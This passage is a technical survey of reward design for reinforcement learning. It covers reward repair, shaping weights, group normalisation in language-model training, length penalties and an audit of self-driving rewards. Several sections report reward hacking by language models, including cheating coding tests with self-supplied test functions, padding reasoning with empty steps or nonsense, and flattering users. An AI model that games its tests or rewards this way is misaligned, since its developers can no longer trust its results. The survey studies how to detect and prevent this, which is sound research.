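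In another test, the researchers took the true pandemic reward and made the penalty for critical cases 20 times too small. Reward repair corrected the resulting behaviour with fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. It used a neural network that adjusts the reward for individual transitions, although multiplying one weight by 20 would have restored the true reward exactly. If a designer suspects that a weight is wrong, the smallest-change program described earlier produces a correction that is far easier to inspect.

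A program, not people, made these comparisons using the true reward, with some random errors, because paying experts for so many would have cost too much. A designer who used the method on a real task would face the same cost. On the tomato grid, performance fell when the researchers doubled the noise. With this change, a pair that the simulated judge had ranked correctly 90 per cent of the time would be ranked correctly only 75 per cent of the time. The method also failed on this grid when the starting reward was a random network, because such a reward contains no information about the task.

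The researchers then trained new agents on the finished rewards to check that the repair didn't depend on one training run. This worked in the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks. Training for longer helped in the pandemic task and did no harm in the traffic task. In the insulin task, longer training eventually made performance worse, and the researchers recommend training new agents for only as long as the agents used in the repair. The insulin reward therefore still contained a fault that an agent could find with more training, much as Pan and colleagues' more capable agents did.

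### What the guarantee promises

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that if two successive rounds of training produce the same policy, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy under the true reward. The proof relies on regret, which here measures how far a trajectory's actions fall short of the best available ones.

A policy that is optimal for the repaired reward has zero regret, so its trajectories rank at least as high under that reward as the reference policy's. If the policy has not changed since the last round, a person has already compared all of these trajectories, and the repaired reward matches every one of those comparisons. The policy's trajectories are then also at least as good as the reference policy's by the true standard.

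The theorem assumes that people judge by regret and never make mistakes, that they compare every possible pair of trajectories from the two policies, and that the program finds the optimal policy for each reward. The experiments used noisy judgements based on total reward, so they don't meet these conditions. The theorem also doesn't show that the policy will ever stop changing. If it does stop, it may be well short of the best policy, because the comparisons no longer lead to any changes once the agent beats the reference policy and the proxy also scores it higher.

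A guarantee of doing at least as well as the reference policy is weak if that policy is poor. In the experiments, a randomly initialised reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one because it still provided a useful contrast, but the guarantee was then only that the final policy would do no worse than acting at random. For the delivery robot, the theorem would ensure that the final policy delivers at least as well as the reference policy, but not that the repaired reward ranks idling above crashing when the door is locked.

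A separate theorem limits the total loss during learning, but it requires extra exploration that the researchers switched off in these experiments.

### Residual reward models

*Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) also adds a learned correction to an existing reward, but fits it with the ordinary preference term and uses no reference policy. It aims to learn robot tasks from fewer comparisons. The starting reward may be learned from demonstrations, written as code by the language model GPT-5, or given by a simple formula, such as minus the distance from the robot's hand to an object.

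Across eight simulated tasks, with ten runs each, the method learned faster than a standard method that started from preferences alone. It also tolerated wrong answers better. When 10 per cent of the simulated answers in a button-pressing task were wrong, a correction to the distance formula succeeded 98.8 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent for learning from preferences alone. With 15 per cent wrong, the success rates fell to 46 and 2.3 per cent.

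Cao and colleagues also had five volunteers make 400 comparisons for a window-opening task, and the corrected reward again led to faster learning and higher success rates. The volunteers saw each clip's total reward as a rough guide, so their judgements were not fully independent of it.

The same approach did badly in tests by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues. On the tomato grid, the agent went straight to the sprinkler. Comparing its own trajectories showed only that passing more tomatoes on the way was better, so it never learned about tomatoes elsewhere. The researchers suspect that the robot tasks went well because the starting rewards already led the robots towards their goals.

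One of Cao and colleagues' results complicates this explanation. They reversed the sign of a distance formula, so that it rewarded moving away, and the corrected reward still produced a success rate of 100 per cent. However, the reversed formula still contains the distance, and their correction takes the starting reward as an input, so the network can learn to reverse the sign again. The sprinkler reward contains no such information about the tomatoes.

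The correction can add or subtract at most 1 per step, so some faults are easier to fix than others. For the delivery robot, subtracting 1 from each of 100 wandering steps is enough to give delivering the highest total reward. But the correction could not raise a one-off crash penalty from 5 to the 10.8 calculated by the smallest-change program. It would have to fix that comparison by rewarding the robot more for standing idle.

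The GPT-5 reward for a walking robot has a fault that reweighting cannot remove. The true reward multiplies a term for posture by a term for speed, while GPT-5's adds terms for speed, uprightness and height. A robot that stands perfectly upright without moving gets a sixth of the maximum under the true reward and half under GPT-5's. A designer could change the weights to match this one case, but the reward would still be a sum rather than a product.

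### Learning the weight of a doubtful term

Sometimes a designer trusts the task reward but doubts an added shaping term. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the program choose how much of the term to use. The agent trains on

true reward + z(s, a) × shaping term,

where the weight z can vary between states and actions. An outer loop adjusts z to increase the agent's return under the true reward alone.

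One experiment tested a program that learns how much weight to give a shaping term. The task was to balance a pole on a cart for up to 200 steps, and the true reward was −1 if the pole fell and 0 otherwise. When the shaping term gave a reward of 0.1 for pushing in the right direction, the average weight rose from 1 to as much as 1.8. When the term was reversed to penalise good moves, agents that used it at full strength performed poorly throughout training. The program learned negative weights, which turned the penalty back into a reward for good moves, and two of its three versions balanced the pole for about 180 steps.

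In both of these tests, using a single weight for the whole term led to faster learning than using a separate weight for each state. The single weight did worse when the term was helpful if the pole leaned one way and harmful if it leaned the other. A designer with no reason to suspect that the term is helpful in some states and harmful in others could therefore start with a single weight, which is also easier to interpret.

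The same method can remove a safety requirement. In five simulated robot tasks, the shaping term discouraged large forces at the robot's joints. Hu and colleagues took the term from earlier work that had used it as a safety constraint, but they judged success only by the task reward. For two of the robots, the hopper and the two-legged walker, their program increased the forces because that raised the task reward. The program worked as specified, since they had classed the limit on force as a hint. If the delivery robot's designer classed the crash penalty as a hint, the program could likewise reduce the penalty whenever more crashes meant more deliveries.

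*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods that change the reward during training, including two-level methods like this one. Bahrpeyma considers it unresolved how quickly a reward can change without making learning unstable.

### Testing against a known true reward

Researchers who know the true reward can score every agent by the same standard and repeat a test under controlled conditions. They can show that one method needs fewer comparisons than another, or that a fault grows worse with training. But the repairs also rely on judgements based on the true reward. Hu and colleagues' program needs the true reward throughout training, and in most of the preference experiments a program used it to answer questions that a person would have to answer in practice.

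In the insulin task, which reward counts as faulty depends on which one the researchers choose as true. Pan and colleagues treated financial cost as the true reward and health risk as the faulty proxy, because a poorer patient might prefer the cheapest treatment. Larger networks reduced the risk but used so much extra insulin that the treatment cost more, even after counting savings on emergency visits at 1,350 dollars each. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reversed the roles, treating health risk as the true reward and cost as the faulty proxy. Both experiments are valid tests of how well an agent or a method fares when one given reward replaces another, but they can't settle which reward a patient should want.

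There may be no single true reward to find. Mechergui and Sreedharan describe a person who wants an agent to press the switch that leads to a safe state but has confused it with the switch that leads to an unsafe one. Any reward that looks right to this person sends the agent to the unsafe state. They prove that in such cases no reward meets the person's expectations both in the world as the person imagines it and in the real world, even though the expectation, to reach the safe state, is the same in both.

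As in the clipping experiments, the scores also don't show whether a repair preserved the comparisons it was supposed to. Suppose the true reward gives the delivery robot 10 for delivering, 0 for standing idle and −5 for crashing. A robot that delivers on 90 per cent of trips and stands idle on the rest averages 9, while one that delivers on 95 per cent and crashes on the rest averages 9.25. The second robot scores higher, although its repaired reward may well rank crashing above standing idle.

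Researchers could easily add a test of whether reward repair preserves correct comparisons. The program already separates the pairs that the original reward ordered correctly from the rest, so researchers could count how many of those correct pairs the repaired reward orders incorrectly. They would also have to include pairs that neither policy produces on its own, such as an idle robot and a crashed one.

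## Experiments on combined rewards in language-model training

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models, usually with several rewards at once. The model is the agent, the prompt is its starting state, and each token it writes (a word or part of a word) is an action. For a maths problem, the developer might give 1 point each for a correct final answer, the required format and staying within a length limit, and subtract points for unsafe content. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a reward can apply to the whole answer, to each step of reasoning or to each token. The mix of rewards also matters in deployed products. The 2025 ChatGPT update that flattered users followed a change to that mix.

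Many developers combine these rewards with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each prompt, the program samples a group of answers, adds up the rewards for each one and computes

advantage = (total reward − group mean) / group spread,

where the spread is the standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely. Totals of 2, 1, 1 and 0, for example, give advantages of 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22.

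This rescaling can change the goal (which answers training favours in the long run) or only the stability (how reliably training reaches those answers). The published experiments often report one score that reflects both.

### Dividing by the spread of the group

Dividing every reward by the same constant doesn't change how policies rank, but GRPO's divisor depends on the sampled answers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect in a group of two answers. Total rewards of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do total rewards of 0 and 2. An answer that meets two requirements therefore gets no stronger a signal than an answer that meets one.

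The same arithmetic weakens severe penalties. Suppose a risky way of answering gets a reward of 1 on 95 per cent of attempts and −100 on the rest, an average of about −4, while a cautious way always gets 0. In groups of two, the risky answer beats the cautious one 95 per cent of the time and the size of its rare loss makes no difference, so training favours it despite its much lower average reward. Larger groups reflect more of the loss, but never all of it, because the advantage of a single answer in a group of K can't fall below −(K − 1)/√K, which is −3.75 for a group of 16.

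*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) measured a change of this kind when the reward included a bonus for diverse answers. With groups of four, the theoretical end point for the split of probability between two answers is 0.875 without the division and 0.686 with it. A nine-billion-parameter model trained with the division ended at 0.695. The division had changed the goal, and longer training would not have removed the difference. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO more generally as reweighting rewards by a factor that depends on the model's current parameters and therefore changes during training.

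When several rewards are summed and the total is then divided, the reward with the largest values tends to determine the divisor. *CorrGRPO* (2026) points out that the division leaves the relative weights as the designer set them, because it comes after the sum. Its method changes only how the divisor is computed, so that a reward measured on a large scale does not dominate the divisor.

### GDPO and separate normalisation

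Liu and colleagues propose a method, GDPO, that normalizes each reward before combining them. For each reward, it subtracts the group mean, divides by the group spread and multiplies the result by the designer's weight. It then adds up the results and rescales the sums across the whole training batch. In the group of two, an answer that meets one requirement gets an advantage of 0.71 and an answer that meets both gets 1.41.

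The experiments compared GDPO with GRPO on three kinds of task. In the first, a model learned to call software tools in a fixed format, with results averaged over five runs. In the second, it solved maths problems with a limit of 4,000 tokens. In the third, it wrote programs, with rewards for passing tests, for keeping successful answers short and for avoiding bugs. The table gives some of the results in per cent, with model sizes in billions of parameters. AIME is a difficult school mathematics competition.

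| Task and measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (1.5 billion): accuracy | 17.9 | 30.2 | 32.8 |
| Tool calls (1.5 billion): correct format | 4.7 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| AIME (1.5 billion): accuracy | 29.8 | 23.1 | 29.4 |
| AIME (1.5 billion): answers over the limit | 91.5 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| AIME (7 billion): accuracy | 55.4 | 50.2 | 53.1 |
| AIME (7 billion): answers over the limit | 85.6 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
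| CodeContests (7 billion): tests passed | 47.3 | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| CodeContests (7 billion): programs with bugs | 29.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

GDPO matched or beat GRPO on every measure in the table, so in these cases it learned more effectively rather than just trading one reward for another. On some easier maths tests, GRPO was slightly more accurate. Part of GDPO's advantage is that its training was more stable. With the smaller maths model, accuracy under GRPO began to fall after about 400 steps, while under GDPO it kept rising. Both methods left the models less accurate on AIME than before training because of the length limit.

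The simplest alternative is to subtract the mean and skip the division. On the tool task, this version of GRPO reached a similar accuracy, but 0 per cent of its answers were in the correct format. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so without the division, differences in format were probably too small to have much effect.

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, found a similar imbalance when they trained models without correct answers to check against. One reward measured how confident the model was, and the other measured how many of its answers agreed. When the program added the rewards before normalising, the confidence reward influenced the updates roughly ten times as strongly as the agreement reward. Normalising them separately helped, but the model still degenerated around step 240 unless the researchers also penalised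 certain large changes to its behaviour.

### What separate normalisation does to the weights

GDPO has the same drawback as normalising the car's progress and collision terms separately, since it divides each weight by that reward's spread. If a share p of answers contains a violation, the spread of a yes-or-no penalty in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). A penalty with weight w then has an effective weight of

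w/√(p(1 − p)).

| Share of answers with the violation | Spread | Effective weight of a 0.1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 1.01 |

The designer's penalty weight of 0.1 therefore acts like 0.23 when a quarter of answers break the rule and like 1.01 when one in a hundred does. The weight on correctness also changes, from 1 to an effective 2 when half of all answers are correct. The designer set the penalty for a violation at a tenth of the reward for a correct answer, but in training on large groups it is about half of that reward when one in a hundred answers breaks the rule.

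Most groups are too small for the last row to apply. A violation with a 1 per cent chance of occurring in each answer is absent from about 85 per cent of groups of 16, and those groups give no signal about it. When one answer in the group contains it, the effective weight is 0.4. As with the car's collisions, the penalty grows stronger as violations become rarer, which a designer may welcome for a safety rule.

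The change can also reverse a comparison. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a short answer earns 0.9, and the program samples four answers.

| Answer | Designer's total | Advantage with separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct but too long (two answers) | 1.0 | 0.42 |
| Wrong but short (one answer) | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Wrong and too long (one answer) | 0 | −1.32 |

Under the designer's weights, a correct long answer scores higher than a wrong short one. GRPO would have kept that order, but normalising each reward separately gives the wrong short answer the larger advantage because short answers are rarer than correct ones in this group.

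A common argument for GDPO is that GRPO loses information about the separate rewards. *BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), which trains models to describe images, proves that GRPO can't distinguish two answers with the same total reward, whatever individual rewards make up that total, and treats this as a loss of information. But a designer who adds rewards together has declared answers with equal totals equally good. A method that separates them no longer follows the stated weights, which matters if the designer meant the weights as exchange rates.

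Weights can also have less effect than the designer expects. Liu and colleagues trained the seven-billion-parameter model with the weight on length set to 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Cutting the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong AIME answers by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only 0.25 made a clear difference. They attribute this to the limit being much easier to meet than the maths is to solve, so the model learns to meet it first whatever its weight.

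They fix this by giving the length reward only for correct answers. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, above the 55.4 per cent before training, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent. Changing the weight then had a more predictable effect. This repair changes the goal by design, because a short wrong answer now gets no reward, and it removes the reversal in the example above.

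### Penalties for caught cheating

Normalisation can also cancel a correction that seems sound in theory. A model learning to program may find a way to pass the tests without solving the problem, for example by supplying its own test function. A stricter check can catch this but may take too many resources to run on every answer. The developer then has to decide which answers to check and what reward to give when the model cheats.

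Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, study reward corrections on programming problems where a pass receives a reward of 3.5 and an ordinary failure receives 0.5. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, four cheat and twelve fail without cheating. Without the strict check, the cheats pass and each has an advantage of about 1.68. The natural correction, treating caught cheats as ordinary failures, gives every answer in the group 0.5, so all the advantages are zero and training on the group does nothing to discourage cheating.

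Li and colleagues instead set the reward for a caught cheat as far below the failure reward as a pass is above it, at 0.5 − 3 = −2.5. Each cheat in the group then has an advantage of −1.68 instead of +1.68. This correction ranks cheating below honest failure, whereas the plain correction ranks them equally, so the two express different goals.

The penalty's size matters much less than its sign. When a group contains only caught cheats and honest failures, dividing by the spread of rewards gives almost the same advantages for any reward below 0.5. In one run, a penalty of −0.25 also suppressed the cheating.

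An oversized penalty can help the cheats that a check misses. Some audits examine answers at random and enlarge the penalty to make up for the ones they skip. In a second environment, where passing earns 1.2 and failing 0.2, a caught cheat gets −5.94. Suppose a group has four cheats and four honest failures, and the audit catches one cheat. The caught cheat's advantage is −2.4, while the three undetected cheats get 0.59 each and the failures only 0.17 each. The large penalty lowers the group's mean and raises its spread, so every other answer gets a positive advantage. Averaged over random audits, the net effect on cheating in such a group is close to zero. Without dividing by the spread, the same correction would discourage cheating as strongly as checking every answer.

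The researchers tested their preferred method on a model with four billion parameters that was already cheating on 24 per cent of its answers. The method checked about a third of the passing answers, starting with the groups where the fewest answers passed, because an undetected cheat has the largest advantage there. Cheating fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs. With the same penalty and budget rule, checking groups in random order left cheating at 36 to 52 per cent late in training. In the second environment, random audits with larger penalties reduced cheating, but the models were 6 to 12 percentage points less accurate on new problems.

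### Length penalties as time penalties

A length penalty reduces a language model's reward for each token it generates, as a time penalty reduces a robot's reward for each step it takes. The model can limit the penalty by answering before it has finished reasoning, just as the robot can by crashing early. Suppose a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and every 1,000 tokens subtract 0.1. A model that uses 8,000 tokens on a hard problem and solves it 60 per cent of the time has an expected return of 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2. If it instead guesses after 100 tokens, with a 5 per cent chance of being right, its expected return is 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04.

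Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, argue that any fixed penalty stops reasoning too early. Let Acc(L) be the accuracy after L tokens, which rises and then levels off at some length L*. With a penalty of λ per token, the model maximises

Acc(L) − λL,

and the best length is where one more token adds exactly λ to accuracy. Below L* an extra token still adds something, and beyond it an extra token adds nothing. A positive λ therefore always puts the best length below L*, where accuracy has not yet peaked.

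The argument depends on accuracy rising smoothly as reasoning gets longer. If a problem needs 2,000 tokens and further reasoning adds nothing, a small enough penalty does not reduce accuracy. Even where the argument holds, the loss of accuracy may be tiny, and a designer who cares about the cost of tokens wants some trade-off between cost and accuracy. The proposed alternative is a schedule that rewards longer reasoning while accuracy is rising and penalises it once accuracy stops improving. This schedule also ends with a positive penalty, so the same argument applies to its final stage, and any advantage would come from what the model learns before then.

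The experiments give little support for using the schedule alone. On a test of 500 maths problems, a model trained only for accuracy scored 81.4 per cent and used 2,771 tokens per answer, while the schedule alone gave 79.0 per cent with 2,204 tokens. Penalising only tokens that a separate model judged unimportant gave 81.4 per cent with 1,734 tokens. Using both methods gave 82.2 per cent with 894 tokens, so most of the benefit seems to depend on combining them.

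Other researchers vary the penalty with the problem or the kind of reasoning. Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, multiply the length penalty on a correct answer by the share of answers in its group that are correct. If only a quarter are correct, the penalty on each of those is a quarter of its usual size. Their 15-billion-parameter model improved on several tests while its reasoning became 30 to 50 per cent shorter. Chen, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning*, reduce the penalty by up to 10 per cent on passages that work out the problem's constraints. This shortened answers by 3 per cent with no change in accuracy.

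### When rewards for length go wrong

In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge whether material on Netflix met guidelines on sensitivity and quality. They rewarded the models only for matching a human's yes-or-no label. After about 70 steps, one model largely stopped reasoning and guessed, because short guesses earned at least as much reward as reasoned answers. The researchers tried three ways of rewarding length to prevent this. The table shows the results on one task, where F1 measures how well the model's labels match people's and 1 is a perfect score.

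| Reward | Tokens per answer | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | About 300 | 0.805 |
| Correct label only | About 170 | 0.749 |
| Correct label, plus a bonus for every token | 8,192 | 0.210 |
| Correct label, minus a penalty for falling short of a target length | About 990 | 0.760 |
| Correct label, plus a length bonus only if the label is correct and the answer is below the target length | About 980 | 0.851 |

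The bonus for every token worked like a living reward. The model wrote repetitive nonsense until it reached the maximum length, much as the delivery robot wandered until time ran out. With the penalty for falling short, the model wrote coherent filler and then guessed. With the last reward, the model gets nothing for filler unless the label is also correct, and performance rose above its starting level.

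Even that reward favors correct answers just short of the target length, because the bonus grows with length and then disappears at the target. A correct answer of 50 tokens therefore gets a smaller reward than a correct answer of 900. The average of about 980 tokens suggests that the model learned this too. The reward suits a developer who believes that longer reasoning helps, but it does not test whether it helps on each question.

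A model trained to describe images can mention more by writing at length, or avoid mistakes by saying little. Ye and colleagues therefore withhold the reward for fluent writing when a description is too much longer or shorter than a reference description. Within the accepted range, length does not directly affect the reward. They argue that a penalty proportional to the difference in length would push the model towards the reference length before it had explored other ways of writing.

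### Token budgets with an adjusting penalty

A developer who knows how many tokens an answer should cost can set a budget and let the program adjust the penalty, as with the crash limit for the delivery robot. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, and Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, both do this. They adjust the multiplier λ after each batch by comparing the average answer length with the budget B. The reward for an answer of L tokens is

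task reward − λ × max(0, L/B − 1).

Without the maximum, the formula would reward the model for every unused token in the budget. LACONIC reports that training with this version drove the model towards extremely short answers.

The two methods limit the penalty differently. LACONIC gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and caps the penalty's weight, λ, at B/(L_max − B), where B is the length budget and L_max is the longest answer allowed in training. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum of 4,000, the cap is 1. Even at that cap, a correct answer of the maximum length earns 1 − 1 = 0, so a wrong answer can never earn more than a correct one.

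LEASH gives 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, subtracts a length penalty, and clips the result to between −1 and 1. A wrong answer is already at −1, so its length doesn't affect its reward. A correct answer eight times as long as the budget gets a penalty of 7λ, so once λ passes about 0.29, it gets the same reward as a wrong answer.

The table shows average results on difficult maths tests, which differ between the two methods.

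| Method and model size | Budget | Accuracy before and after (%) | Tokens before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEASH, 1.5 billion | 4,000 | 33.1 → 33.9 | 15,727 → 5,873 |
| LEASH, 4 billion | 12,000 | 75.5 → 74.6 | 19,553 → 14,428 |
| LEASH, 4 billion | 8,000 | 75.5 → 70.1 | 19,553 → 12,042 |
| LACONIC, 1.5 billion (DeepScaleR) | 2,000 | 51.1 → 50.3 | 5,176 → 2,462 |
| LACONIC, 1.5 billion (DeepSeek) | 1,500 | 46.7 → 44.6 | 9,940 → 2,914 |

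Training can therefore shorten answers considerably with little loss of accuracy, but a tight budget can reduce accuracy much more, as the third row shows. The losses also differ between tests, which can't be seen from the averages. In the last row, accuracy dropped from 82.9 to 81.9 per cent on a standard maths test but from 30.0 to 24.2 per cent on AIME, where problems need more reasoning. In every row, the average answer still exceeded the budget, because the program enforces the budget only on the training problems.

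The benefit of adjusting the penalty is less certain. The smaller LEASH model reached 31.5 per cent accuracy with a fixed penalty and 33.9 per cent with an adjusting one. The larger model, with the tighter budget, reached 69.9 per cent with a fixed penalty and 70.1 per cent with an adjusting one. The researchers tried only one fixed penalty for each model, so a better-chosen one might have closed the gap for the smaller model.

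Both methods also normalise rewards within each group, which can cancel the multiplier λ. If every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only in the length term, which λ multiplies, and dividing by their spread removes λ. A multiplier of 0.01 then discourages long answers as strongly as a multiplier of 1. Gradual changes to λ therefore affect only groups with both right and wrong answers. On problems easy enough that every answer is correct, the pressure to shorten answers remains until λ reaches zero.

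### Clip and Delta for step-by-step rewards

Some developers reward each step of reasoning as well as the final answer, using a second model that scores how likely each step is to be right. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found that a small language model trained this way did worse at maths than one rewarded only for correct answers. Each step earned a positive score, so the scores acted as a living reward (a reward for each extra step), and the model learned to add steps. Some of these steps contained only a single word or an emoji, and one solution had a return of 146.

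Gao and colleagues proposed two repairs. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

min(score − η, 0).

With a threshold of 0.9, good steps with scores of 0.98 and 0.94 receive 0, and an empty step with a score of 0.12 loses 0.78, so padding a solution with empty steps no longer raises its total reward. However, if honest steps on a hard problem score only 0.6, each loses 0.3, and Clip becomes a time penalty that favours giving up early.

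The second repair, Delta, rewards each step except the last with the difference between its score and that of a neighbouring step. The last step receives only the reward for a correct answer. The scores cancel when the differences are added up, so the total from step scores can't exceed a single score, however many steps the model writes. Also clipping the differences would prevent this cancellation, as with the shaping terms described earlier.

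Both repairs stabilised training on two sets of maths problems, with models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. They also corrected the goal, because the original combined reward was higher for endless padding than for solving the problem.

### A bounded reward that still took over

Gao and colleagues used an older training algorithm, PPO, which does not compare answers in groups. A later test suggests that a bound on the total is not enough under GRPO. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, trained language-model agents on household tasks in a text-based simulator. Success earned 10 and failure 0. At each step the agent also predicted what it would observe next and earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. These prediction rewards could total at most 0.1 in absolute value over an episode.

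The earlier result on limited totals implies that such a small term can reverse the order of two policies only if their task returns differ by 0.2 or less. Yet every run on the household tasks that kept this reward with the usual normalisation collapsed, and the agents ended up predicting their observations almost perfectly while completing almost no tasks.

The cause lies in groups where every attempt fails. Suppose four failed attempts earn 0, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.1 from prediction. Subtracting their mean and dividing by their small spread gives advantages of −0.93, −0.46, 0 and 1.39. One success among four attempts has an advantage of 1.5, so a reward of 0.1 for prediction can affect training about as strongly as a reward of 10 for success. Making the coefficient smaller does not help, because the division cancels it. Wang tried coefficients of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the agents finished with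 success rates of 1, 0 and 1 per cent.

When Wang subtracted the mean but removed the division, the agents did as well as agents without the prediction reward. In the tool-calling experiment, by contrast, removing the division stopped the model from learning the format. Both results are consistent with the division amplifying whatever small differences remain in a group. This amplification helps when the small term is a real requirement, but harms when the term is a hint that the agent can satisfy without doing the task. The division did not change the ranking set by the written reward, so a designer who checked only the reward function would have missed the fault.

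### Bounded rewards in preference training

For open-ended requests, there may be no correct answer to check. Developers instead train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, and then train the language model to earn a high score from it. Very high scores are often a sign that the language model has found a flaw in the reward model. Fu and colleagues address this in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) with a method called Preference As Reward. They subtract the score of a reference answer and pass the difference d through an S-shaped curve:

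reward = 1/(1 + e^−d).

As in preference-based reward repair, the reward is the modelled probability that people would prefer the new answer to the reference. The method averages this probability over several reference answers to make training steadier. An answer that scores the same as the reference gets a reward of 0.5, one that scores 4 points higher gets 0.98, and one that scores 10 points higher gets just under 1. The language model therefore gains very little by raising its score from 4 to 10 points above the reference.

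With one reference answer, the curve keeps the order of any two answers to the same prompt, but it can change which policy has the higher average reward. Suppose one policy always scores 1 point above the reference, while another scores 10 above half the time and 3 below the other half. The second has the higher average before the curve is applied, 3.5 against 1, but the lower average afterward, 0.52 against 0.73. This arguably brings the goal closer to the original data, since people chose between answers without saying how much better one was.

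The curve flattens at the bottom as well as the top. An answer 5 points worse than the reference gets a reward of 0.007 and an answer 10 points worse gets 0.00005, so a terrible answer is penalised hardly any more than a bad one. A developer who relies on the reward model to penalise dangerous answers would need a separate term for them. If the training program then divides by the group's spread, it can also undo the protection that the flattening provides at the top. In a group of two answers that score 4 and 10 points above the reference, the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71.

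## Audits of published rewards, studies of designers and reports from deployed systems

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose an edit and measured its effect. Outside such experiments, a paper usually presents only the finished reward, without the earlier versions or the reasons for each change, and companies seldom publish even that. Evidence about everyday reward design comes from audits of finished rewards, one observational study of experts designing them, and accounts that companies gave after something had gone wrong.

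### Nineteen driving papers and eight checks

Knox and colleagues audited the rewards in 19 papers on self-driving cars. They included every such paper they had found at a leading robotics or machine-learning venue when they began, plus several from driving venues. They studied ten of the papers closely and wrote to the researchers for missing details. The audit has eight checks. Failing any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward, but failing any of the others is only a warning.

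| Check | Sign of trouble | Result for the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward includes hints on how to drive, with no guarantee that they leave the best policies unchanged | 13 of 19 used shaping |
| Order of outcomes | The reward ranks two drives in an order that people would reverse | 7 of 9 ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The indifference point accepts more risk than people do | All 9 accepted too much |
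| Learnable loopholes | The trained agent has a bad habit that earns reward | One mild case |
| Missing terms | The reward ignores an outcome that matters | Not counted |
| Redundant terms | Two terms measure the same outcome | Not counted |
| Trial and error | The designer tuned the reward by watching agents train | 8 of 8 who described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits the reward, discount factor, ending rules or length of a time step | 9 of 10 |

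Counting shaped rewards takes some judgement, because the papers don't state a true reward to compare with. Knox and colleagues were confident that 13 papers used reward shaping and thought two more arguably did. The shaping terms included penalties for leaving the centre of the lane, changing lanes or steering anywhere but straight ahead, and a bonus for overtaking. Each is a rule of thumb that is sometimes wrong. For instance, a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

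The audit studied ten rewards closely, including eight of the 13 shaped ones. None of those eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Only one, on a racing game, discussed the harm the shaping did. Its reward for staying in the middle of the track kept the car from taking the best line through the bends, which is the mild loophole in the table.

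Redundant terms make later edits risky. If a reward penalises both collisions and repair costs, it penalises a dented bumper twice. A designer who lowers the repair weight to make the car drive less timidly also reduces the total penalty for every collision.

### Seven rewards that favour a crash

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They could calculate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and the crashing car had the higher return under seven. One of the seven came from the racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply, so the fairer count is six out of eight.

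Knox and colleagues set out the arithmetic in an appendix to the first version of the audit. These are four of the rewards:

| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Complete the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving (Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2017) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Town driving (Liang and colleagues, 2018) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 |
| Roundabout (Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka, 2019) | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
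| Intersection (Isele and colleagues, 2018) | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The first three rewards have the delivery robot's original fault. They give points for speed or progress throughout the trip but penalise a crash only once. On the roundabout, the car earns up to 5 for its speed every tenth of a second, minus a time penalty of 0.1, and loses 10 for a collision. It therefore earns more than 600 in half a trip before the crash. The collision penalty would have to exceed 661 for such a trip to rank below staying parked.

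Dosovitskiy and colleagues, who introduced the CARLA driving simulator, used a reward that gives 1 for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 times the collision damage. Under the audit's interpretation, damage ranges from 0 to 1, so wrecking the car subtracts as much reward as the car gains from 0.02 millimetres of progress.

For these calculations, Knox and colleagues assumed that the car drove almost perfectly before the crash, and they often had to guess the length of the trip. They also left out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. Including it doesn't change the ranking for the roundabout, where the crash still scores higher, roughly 520 to −29, with the paper's own discount factor of 0.99.

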